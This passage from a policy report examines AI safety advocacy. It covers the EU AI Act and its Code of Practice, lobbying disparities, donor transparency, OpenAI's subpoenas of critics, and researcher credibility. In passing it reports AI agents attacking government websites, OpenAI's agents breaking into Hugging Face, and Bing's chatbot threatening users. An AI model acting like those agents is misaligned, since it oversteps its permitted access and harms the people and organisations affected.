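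That summer, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told the Commission that the law should cover general-purpose systems. Otherwise, it argued, the duties would fall on small companies that built products on models whose workings they could not inspect. In November 2021, a Council draft from Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, largely exempted these systems. France, the next chair, proposed duties for them in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

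That timing is the best evidence that early advocacy mattered, since ChatGPT cannot explain the change. It does not show that FLI caused the change, because researchers and other civil society groups were making similar arguments. Companies were lobbying the other way. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, according to documents that Time magazine obtained.

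ChatGPT then made general-purpose models a central issue. In June 2023, the Parliament voted to require developers of these models, which it called foundation models, to assess and reduce risks before release. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models and preferred codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it.

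Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023 that would require all developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers whose models posed systemic risk would also have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The three governments failed to keep the duties voluntary, but they got a code of practice as the main way for companies to comply.

The final law's compute threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of California's, low enough to include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, that is up to €300 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

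### Who won what in the Code of Practice

The act left the details to a Code of Practice, which gave advocates another chance to influence them. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 companies, nonprofits and researchers took part. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 open letters on AI risk, led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Model developers had separate workshops with the drafters, and civil society groups complained that this gave the companies too much influence.

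The experts published three drafts before the final code came out in July 2025, more than two months late. The table covers the code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

| Subject | Final code | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every developer must assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Safety groups, more than groups concerned with discrimination and other rights |
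| Other risks, including those to fundamental rights | Developers consider whether they apply to the model | Mostly companies |
| Outside testing | Required, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified tester | Safety groups, with a significant exception for companies |
| Safety frameworks and model reports | Full versions go to the EU's AI Office; developers publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Companies |
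| Incident reports | Due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Safety groups |

The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, a stricter requirement than California's rule on thefts. But the public learns less under the EU's approach, because California makes large developers publish their frameworks.

The division between safety groups and human rights groups matters for future coalitions. Both wanted strong rules, but the code's narrower list of compulsory risks suited groups worried about catastrophe much better. Groups that had spent years fighting biased algorithms could fairly feel that the code made their subject optional.

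OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does. The refusals give some support to Reynolds's worry, since Britain would have less power than the EU over a company that objected, though Meta did not withdraw from the European market.

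### The simplification package

A week before the code came out, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the act's main duties for two years. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date would be August 2028.

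Late technical standards from CEN and CENELEC were also a reason, because companies would have had to obey the rules before they knew the accepted way to comply. More than 120 civil society groups and unions opposed the wider package, which also loosened privacy rules, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. They argued that the EU was rewarding the companies that had fought the law from the start.

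Negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments reached a deal in May 2026. It gave companies the delays but set fixed dates, whereas the Commission had wanted the timing to depend partly on when standards were ready. The Commission had also tried to remove a public registration duty for companies that decide their systems are not high-risk after all, but the deal kept it. The deal also banned AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent.

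The delay had little effect on what safety groups had won. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, as scheduled. The high-risk rules, which would protect people facing AI decisions about a job or a loan, were delayed by about 16 months.

### What the lobbying data show

Industry has far more access to the British government than its critics do. Using official disclosures from late 2024 through 2025, lgonza counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry had 8.7 times as many meetings as all non-industry groups combined. Those groups had 28 meetings there, while Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37.

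The comparison is somewhat unfair, because ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers, whose meetings Britain does not record centrally. The disclosures also leave out special advisers, informal contacts and most of the work of in-house lobbyists. Some of the disclosed meetings were probably about investment or public contracts, not regulation.

In Brussels, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the Transparency Register to estimate that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in 2025, a third more than in 2023. That is more than seven times the Future of Life Institute's worldwide revenue in 2024. But the estimate covers all technology policy, from privacy to competition, and relies on companies' own reports. It also excludes lobbying of national governments. If Mistral persuaded ministers in Paris to oppose rules on foundation models,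 that was probably the most effective lobbying of the negotiation, but its cost would not necessarily appear in the EU's register.

### Which methods changed the text

The advocates who changed European law worked on texts that people in power already intended to finish. FLI argued for covering general-purpose models while the Parliament and the Council were still writing their amendments. The safety provisions in the code were due in large part to the choice of drafters, since Bengio already took loss of control seriously. Neither success depended on large protests or on hundreds of politicians signing a statement.

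ControlAI had no such text in Britain, so it tried to create demand for one. It has come closest to changing the law with the government's October clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Seven months earlier, Sobel had proposed emergency powers over AI in the same bill. In a statement on October 12, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister said the government was considering how the bill could protect against loss of control. ControlAI had spent almost two years explaining that risk to politicians.

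The campaign may have helped, but reports that AI agents had attacked government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada emerged in the weeks before the statement and gave ministers a stronger reason to act. The clause also differs from Sobel's amendment, which would have let ministers shut systems down. The government has not changed its position on the superintelligence ban, the demand for which ControlAI can take most of the credit.

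Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law shows how much more support it can take to persuade a British government to legislate. From 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organizations joined the coalition, and 412 MPs, or 64 percent of the Commons, signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill within 18 months, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. By lgonza's figures, ControlAI recruited politicians faster than most of the campaigns compared, with a staff of 9 to 15, about a tenth the size of Friends of the Earth's. But about half of its 93 supporters in Westminster are peers, so fewer than one in ten MPs support it.

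## Disclosing funders and answering charges of a billionaire-funded lobby

Public First's dependence on Anthropic fits a broader accusation against AI safety advocates. The strongest version is that a few donors linked to effective altruism pay for groups that present themselves as independent of one another. A senator might hear the same warning from a think tank, a fellow in the senator's office, a news article and a lobbyist without knowing that one foundation helped pay for all four.

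Effective altruism is a movement that urges donors to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and some of its members prioritize preventing human extinction. Critics most often name Good Ventures as a funder. It is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has no staff and works through an adviser, Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The adviser was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

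### How the charge changed sides

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The institute pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies, as a 1970 law allows. Each of the three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers.

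The critics in that article mostly wanted stricter rules on the harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias and privacy, and that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition.

Two years later, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, made nearly the opposite complaint, that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to a small group of donors, including Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the convicted crypto executive Sam Bankman-Fried.

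In April 2026 the Washington Examiner made the charge of billionaire-funded lobbying against Encode's and the Secure AI Project's campaigns in Republican-led states. By October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) had alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

These articles combine the claims that the money is concentrated, that it is hidden, that it dictates what groups say, and that it serves Anthropic. The evidence differs greatly from claim to claim.

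### Concentrated money, partly hidden

The concentration of funding is well documented. Moskovitz and Tuna supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has handled, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy provided almost all the funding for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with grants of $55 million and $42 million. Open Philanthropy also gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation in the spring of 2023. With the first Horizon fellowships, these grants total about $121 million.

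That is close to the $125 million Leading the Future received from its main backers, but the grants went back to 2019 and paid mostly for research. The larger totals are even less useful as measures of lobbying. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion covers efforts by several donors to study or reduce extinction risk. Open Philanthropy spent about $50 million on technical safety research in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* says six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave away $1.25 billion in 2025, but Coefficient, the largest funder in the field, also pays for malaria nets.

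Some advocates also rely on other billionaires. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Examiner found in tax filings that grantmakers linked to Omidyar were still funding the group. This supports the Examiner's claim that liberal donors fund Encode, but it weakens the claim that Moskovitz is behind the whole field.

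The charge of secrecy is partly true. Open Philanthropy published many of its grants in an online database, and private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, so outsiders can add up much of this money. Other links are harder to see. The Secure AI Project does not name its donors. According to InfluenceWatch, a critical reference site, Coefficient's network includes a political arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Horizon's director did not answer when Politico asked what share of its budget still came from Open Philanthropy, and an Open Philanthropy spokesperson would not give an updated total.

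Horizon also said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Politico found a 2022 document that said the program would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks," but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document gave a senator's office good reason to ask about a fellow's funding, though it does not prove that Horizon screened out skeptics.

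### Whether donors dictate positions

The evidence that donors dictate positions rests mostly on timing. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed several policy advocates a proposal for licensing AI developers. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the proposal was unfinished and that funders could not influence its conclusions. The email shows that someone at an institution Open Philanthropy funded was lobbying quietly, but not that the foundation asked him to.

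A donor can shape a field by funding people who already agree with it and declining to fund the rest, without giving anyone orders. The Center for AI Policy, for example, closed after funders it had counted on gave it nothing. Ten groups with the same main funder are therefore weaker evidence of broad support than ten groups with separate funders, even if everyone in them is sincere.

There is little evidence for Sacks's larger claim, that this money manufactured public distrust. He pointed to polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show the effect of American philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people's main worries are cheating, bias and job losses, "not the ones the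 billionaires talk about." The polls on jobs and data centers support Adelstein. Weiss-Blatt's map lists hundreds of separate organizations that use similar language, which is not enough to show that they coordinate. The Examiner has better evidence of coordination in the three state campaigns, but only between two groups.

### Whether the money serves Anthropic

Moskovitz does have financial ties to Anthropic. He took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. In 2023, an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki.

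The accusation has grown as Anthropic's share price has risen. Bass (2026), writing on X, put Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic at more than $7.7 billion and said it made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. He argued that this makes the whole field, including the evaluator METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, depend on Anthropic's success. He concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll."

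That conclusion is wrong even if his figures are right. Grantees of a foundation that owns Anthropic shares are not on Anthropic's payroll, and Anthropic cannot end their grants the way it could fire an employee. But the foundation can give more if Anthropic's shares rise, which is a conflict of interest regardless of anyone's motives.

More money of this kind is coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

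Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. Coefficient has since promised to fund malaria nets with some future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). These commitments answer the suggestion that he wants to get richer, but not the concern that his grantees will treat Anthropic leniently.

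The grantees' record is better evidence on that point. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 when Anthropic would not support the bill as written. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed the licensing system that critics said would protect the company, because it "looks like picking winners," as he put it in June 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, evidently did not think Coefficient's funding disqualified Redwood Research, since it brought Redwood in to help investigate the break-in by OpenAI's own agents at the AI company Hugging Face.

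Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that rules for frontier models put costs on rich companies and spare smaller ones. That describes the later state laws well, because their main duties fall only on large companies. The argument is less convincing for licensing, because a small company that wanted to build a frontier model would need a license too.

### The OpenAI subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used the courts to find out who was funding its critics. Elon Musk was suing to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business, and Encode had filed a brief that also opposed the change. A party to a lawsuit can subpoena outsiders, legally requiring them to hand over documents. In early August, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025).

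According to thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI asked for any documents on Musk's involvement in founding Encode and any communications with him or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked about Encode's funders. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes the most disputed request, which was for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI." Several other small groups that had criticized the restructuring, including CANI, also faced subpoenas or complaints from OpenAI.

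OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said that Encode's support for Musk's side and its failure to "fully" disclose its funding raised legitimate questions. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with someone who had a competing commercial interest, Fortune (2025) reported. Kwon added that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them," according to The Decoder.

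Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation. He said Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to it and was not behind SB 53, and that the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk did not exist. Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog and a weak source for a legal outcome, reports that Encode formally told OpenAI it had no money from Musk and that OpenAI did not pursue the matter. OpenAI continued to pursue Musk himself, and in April 2026 it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

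OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk, since Encode had chosen to take part in his case. Its reason for requesting every document about a state AI bill that OpenAI had opposed is much less clear, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's corporate structure. Those documents could have shown OpenAI how Encode lobbied and whom it had spoken to.

The subpoenas could also have been expensive for Encode, which had three staff at the time, but it found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. According to Qureshi, the dispute helped Encode by bringing it more attention than it had ever had.

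### The same tests for the industry

The industry's money is at least as concentrated. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the $125 million for Leading the Future came from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's two founders. These donors also have a more direct commercial interest than Moskovitz, because they run or invest in AI companies and Leading the Future opposes rules that would bind those companies.

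As a super PAC, Leading the Future has to name its donors, but it is less open about where the money goes. Its Republican affiliate, American Mission, has spent $17.4 million since December 2025 through a Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group. Its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, has spent $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants. Bot Mutiny, summarizing The Intercept's investigation, says the payments covered everything from advertising to consulting.

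On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about payments from AI industry-funded super PACs to two companies. Super PACs have to report whom they pay. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) argues that neither company is a genuine vendor independent of the super PAC that pays it. Both companies registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). If the allegation is right, the super PACs' filings conceal which pollsters, consultants and ad makers did the work.

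Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. No one has ruled on the complaint, and in late October the FEC did not have enough commissioners to act on it. The public record shows that the network routed the money through new companies, but not that it broke the law.

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, described more than 500,000 people on its list as "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to collect their details, or about $1 to $1.20 per person for a list of 500,000. The ads asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China." Some said "Congress must act now," which a reader could take as a call for regulation.

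The people on the list are probably real, but giving an email address in response to an ad is weak evidence of commitment. Transformer, whose main funder supports safety groups, also criticized the other side, noting that Public First Action campaigns against "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

### What each group discloses

The table combines the Examiner's and Koltai's reporting with the groups' own statements and tax data.

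| Group | What the public can learn about its money | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its main donors and many of its grants | Some grants and political gifts |
| Center for AI Safety | About $9.2 million from Good Ventures in 2023 | Donors who do not report their own gifts |
| Encode | Some funders, including Omidyar's philanthropies and the Future of Life Institute | A complete list with amounts |
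| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A promise to take money from individuals and not from industry | Names it chooses not to publish |
| Secure AI Project | Its leaders' past work at Open Philanthropy | Its donors |
| Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic; its gifts to super PACs | Its other donors |
| Leading the Future | Its donors, by law | The vendors behind the two Delaware companies |
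| Build American AI | $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025 | Any other donors |

The safety network is less transparent than the other network about the source of its election money. Public First Action gave its three super PACs $24.3 million, according to figures Koltai cites. The super PACs' filings list Public First Action as the donor but not the people who gave it the money. Anthropic, its only publicly known donor, says its own gifts could not be used for election work. If so, the donors who paid for that work are not publicly known.

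Coefficient Giving is unusually frank about another kind of conflict, stating in its conflict of interest policy that many staff have "close personal ties" to organizations that benefit from its grants. Other groups publish less. According to the blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, and he also led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. The post says that SaferAI has no published policy on disclosing conflicts and that no regulator requires one. It also cites three downgrades as a sign that SaferAI's ratings are not simply friendly.

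### Naming donors or protecting them

The case for naming all donors is that people judge a message partly by who paid for it. Campaign Legal Center's *“Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* describes committees that form shortly before an election to keep voters from learning who is behind them. The argument also applies to lobbying. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico to imagine a pro-Israel lobbying group paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that seemed independent. Most people who would object to that arrangement should also want to know who pays for an AI fellow.

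Disclosure often helps advocates too. A reporter who finds a funder in a tax return can present it as a secret, which is harder if the group's website already lists that funder. If Encode had published a full list of its funders, Kwon could not have complained about undisclosed funding, though Encode would still have faced questions about Musk.

The case for privacy is that donors to unpopular causes can face retaliation. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organization, to name its members, who risked losing their jobs or being attacked. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. An engineer at an AI company who gives to a group lobbying against that company has reason to stay anonymous, and OpenAI's subpoenas made fear of retaliation more reasonable.

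The argument for keeping donors anonymous is weaker for large gifts and for election spending. The Supreme Court has generally upheld disclosure of election spending, including in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that allowed corporations to spend on campaigns. A billionaire or an AI company also has much less to fear from being named than an engineer does. Nonprofits that lobby in Brussels already disclose their large donors.

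A group could answer the charge and still keep most of its donors anonymous by naming anyone who provides more than 5 percent of its budget and disclosing that donor's stakes in AI companies and any conditions on the gift. A group with a $2 million budget would name donors who gave more than $100,000, such as a foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares, but not an engineer who gave $500.

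## Keeping research credible while advocating

The argument for researchers staying out of politics starts from the idea that policymakers listen to them because they seem to follow the evidence. Advocacy rewards people for sounding certain and leaving out inconvenient findings, so a researcher who campaigns for a bill may lose the trust that made their advice valuable, even if they disclose every donor.

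Policymakers want more than evidence, however. Green-Lowe says Congress looks for laws that are popular as well as good policy. *There is not one public* cites research showing that people are more willing to let scientists influence policy if they think the scientists care about the public interest.

The claim about selective statements is easier to support. For example, some supporters of SB 1047 played down how much the bill would add to developers' liability. Experiments can test whether advocacy makes audiences trust researchers less.

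### What the experiments found

Most of these experiments concern climate science. In one, researchers at George Mason University showed a representative sample of US adults Facebook posts by a fictional scientist. In five of six cases, advocacy did not harm the credibility of the scientist or the scientist's colleagues, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017). The exception was a post in favor of nuclear power, the most controversial of the policies.

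A Dutch experiment found that advocacy slightly increased a scientist's credibility. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 people one of two versions of an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. One version was neutral. In the other, the professor told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers rated both versions above 5 out of 7 for credibility. But readers who cared less about climate change trusted the professor a little less when he advocated, and the advocacy did not make readers in general feel more called to act.

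Endorsing a candidate is much riskier. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) reports telling a random half of 4,260 US adults that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge fell by 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the existing gap between them and Biden supporters. The share of Trump supporters who chose a *Nature* article when offered articles about vaccines fell from 37 to 23 percent, and their trust in American scientists in general fell slightly. The endorsement had little effect on participants' opinions of either candidate.

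These results suggest that AI researchers can usually support a safety bill without losing much public trust, unless the bill is very controversial, but that they should avoid endorsing candidates. The Center for AI Policy endorsed two candidates for Congress, which makes more sense for a lobbying group than for a laboratory that wants both parties to believe its results.

The experiments tested members of the public, who read one message and never met the scientist. A congressional aide who meets the same researcher every few months may judge them differently, and so may other scientists. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes losing credibility with the public from losing it with peers, who decide whether a researcher's work is objective.

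### The case for speaking

If researchers who have found a danger in a model say nothing, legislators will hear mainly from the companies that profit from it. The public seems to want scientists to speak. In a 2021 study that van Sebille and colleagues review, 74 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Germans said climate scientists should advocate for specific policies. Advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest.

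Researchers have a stronger duty to speak about dangers than about remedies. A biologist who has tested whether a model can help someone make a pathogen should tell legislators the results, but may have no special knowledge of whether companies should report incidents within 72 hours or 15 days. Guidelines on advocacy by scientists recommend that they stay within their expertise and make clear whether they are speaking as scientists or as citizens.

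Former staff of the Center for AI Policy argue that funders have paid for too much research and too little advocacy. They estimate that AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate, so it produces more ideas than advocates can explain to Congress. One former employee estimated that direct advocacy gets between 1 and 15 percent of AI safety funding. Someone familiar with the field's funding told that employee that their best guess was 2.5 percent, or about $20 million of roughly $800 million a year. These figures are very uncertain because funders do not publish all their grants.

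The main reply is that failed advocacy can do more lasting damage than failed research. Advocates also need research that people outside their movement will accept. The ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't show the right balance, since some governance research is meant for companies or other governments.

### Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

Financial interests can damage a researcher's credibility more directly. Dan Hendrycks directs CAIS, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI security tools. He testified for the bill on July 2, 2024, and Gray Swan launched publicly two weeks later. Friedman pointed out in *California's Controversial AI Bill* that the bill required outside audits and could bring Gray Swan customers.

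Hendrycks answered that the audits would check whether developers had done what they said, as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Friedman objected that developers could still use Gray Swan's tools to produce the data that auditors would examine. The concern was reasonable because a law that requires testing can benefit a company that sells testing tools, even if the company conducts no audits.

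On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and become an unpaid adviser. It said it had no position on the bill and would not become an auditing company. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million.

Giving up that much money is strong evidence that Hendrycks was not supporting the bill to get rich. The bill did not make the audits mandatory until an Assembly committee amended it in June, which weakens the suggestion that he designed it to create a market. But he gave up the stake only after he had testified and critics had raised the issue. Fortune (2024) was still reporting the accusation in November, after the veto. Hendrycks avoided the problem at Elon Musk's xAI, which he advises on safety, by taking a $1 salary and no equity, according to TIME.

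### Researchers who sign letters

A researcher who signs a letter endorses all of it. The September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and that leading companies had broken the public trust "time and again." An AI researcher may have professional evidence for the first claim but only a personal opinion on the second.

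FAR.AI signed as an organization, so people who read its research now know what kind of law it wants. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Girish Sastry of Guidelight, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and the AI researcher Alexander Turner signed as individuals. An individual signature does not commit the signer's colleagues, but the letter listed most of these signers' organizations beside their names, and many readers will connect the two. The evaluator METR, which needs the trust of both companies and their critics to do its work, did not sign.

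### Disputed evidence on biological weapons

Lobbyists on both sides can misuse research on whether AI helps people make biological weapons. A good study measures marginal risk, meaning how much more people can do with an AI model than with existing tools such as search engines. Suppose 12 of 20 volunteers work out a dangerous procedure with a chatbot, and 11 of 20 with a search engine. The chatbot has made almost no difference, but a campaigner could truthfully say that most people who used it succeeded.

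Opponents can overstate reassuring results. In January 2024, RAND reported that language models had made no statistically significant difference to the quality of attack plans in an exercise. SB 1047 was meant for more powerful models, so the result could not show that the bill was unnecessary. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress made a similar mistake when they told Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. By mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both raised their assessments of the biological risk from their latest models.

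Green-Lowe's argument for the Nucleic Acid Screening Act rested on a forecast that terrorists could soon use AI to design a dangerous protein sequence and order it by mail. He could have defended the bill without the forecast, because checking who buys synthetic DNA also helps stop attackers who don't use AI.

### How much evidence a law needs

The SB 1047 campaign led to a broader argument about evidence. On September 24, 2024, five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora, Fei-Fei Li and 14 colleagues published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard," and warned that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators did not understand the risks. They also said that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in existing policies.

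One proposal called for more research on marginal risk, greater transparency from developers, and monitoring of harm after models are released. It also called for researchers and policymakers to agree in advance on how to respond to particular events, such as a model gaining a dangerous ability. People who disagree about how quickly AI will advance could still agree on such a plan.

Transformer noted that many people calling for "evidence-based policy" doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the phrase implied SB 1047 had no evidence behind it.

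In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence they lack. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded on its tenth mission.

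Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish limits on what developers may do with AI from rules about how they work. Weak evidence may be a reason to delay a ban on certain uses of a model, but it is a reason to adopt requirements such as risk assessments and incident reports sooner, because they produce evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

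The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Bommasani and colleagues also favored transparency and said a registry of powerful models might help. But they did not define "highly committal," so opponents could apply the phrase to almost any bill. SB 1047 contained both transparency rules and more committal ones. Casper and colleagues' argument clearly supports the bill's audits and incident reports, but not necessarily its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

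Casper and colleagues may underestimate the burden of their proposals. They say it would be light partly because leading developers had already promised to do much of the work, but that reason doesn't apply to developers that had made no such promise.

The more a rule costs, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. A rule that halved a 1 in 100 annual chance of a $10 billion disaster would prevent $50 million in expected damage a year, enough to justify an annual cost of $20 million. If the chance was really 1 in 1,000, the rule would prevent only $5 million a year, which would not justify that cost. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has the past data to estimate such probabilities for advanced AI. The estimates are unreliable, as they say, but that is also a reason to distrust confident claims that the risk is low.

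### Safeguards and their limits

Groups that do both research and lobbying often put them in separate legal entities. This separates the money, but the same people may still work for both. Hendrycks ran the research charity, testified for SB 1047 and promoted a campaign page that the lobbying arm had paid for. A group can also bar lobbyists from influencing research findings and researchers from lobbying. These rules are hard to maintain in a small organization, and they do little good if the director is involved in both research and lobbying.

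Conflict-of-interest statements work only if they are specific. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 authors who called for evidence-based policy had not disclosed ties to companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations," but did not name the companies. Several have since disclosed their ties in print.

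The two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists who acknowledge their values may seem less credible, depending partly on whether the audience shares those values. But van Sebille and colleagues describe other research in which a persuasive tone did not reduce trust when scientists were open about their motives.

Stating uncertainty keeps a claim accurate and doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive. The professor in the Dutch experiment admitted that the exact effects of climate policy were hard to calculate, and readers still found him credible. In lobbying, though, an aide summarizing a report for a legislator can easily leave out a caveat. Opponents can also quote the caveat as a reason to wait, as the tobacco industry did with uncertainty about the harms of smoking.

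Peer review can catch faulty methods, but it doesn't ensure that researchers study the most important questions. Reviewers may also share the authors' assumptions or financial ties. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of computer science academics had received money from big technology companies or worked for them. Review also takes months, which is too long for an article meant to influence a decision a governor will make that week.

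### Switching between persuasion and open inquiry

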